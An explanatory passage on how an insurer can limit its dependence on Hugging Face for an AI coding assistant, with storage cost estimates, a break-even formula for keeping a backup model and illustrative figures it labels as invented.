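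Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to competitors' models, cloud services and chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Even if he keeps that promise, one break-in or technical failure at Hugging Face could affect very many companies. The insurer can cheaply reduce its dependence on the site by storing its own copy of every model and adapter it uses. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, its 54-gigabyte uncompressed model would cost about $1 a month to store.

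Maintaining a second model costs much more, because staff have to adapt instructions and repeat tests whenever either model changes. On average, the expense is worthwhile if

*pDL*(1 − *q*) > *C*

where *p* is the expected number of interruptions a year, *D* their average length in days, *L* the loss per day, *q* the chance that the same event also disables the second model, and *C* the yearly cost of keeping it ready. Suppose an 18-day interruption happens once every three years, costs $20,000 a day, and has a 50% chance of affecting both models. The second model would save $60,000 a year on average, which justifies spending $40,000 on it. If programmers could manage without the assistant at a cost of only $2,000 a day, the saving would be $6,000 and the insurer would do better to wait out the interruption. All these figures are invented.

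A second supplier also adds security risks, since another company may receive the insurer's source code and staff have another set of credentials to protect. Running a stored open-weight model on the insurer's own machines avoids sharing the code with another company, if the insurer has enough hardware. Whichever backup it chooses, the insurer should approve the model in advance and use it for a full working day every few months, because an untested backup may fail when needed.
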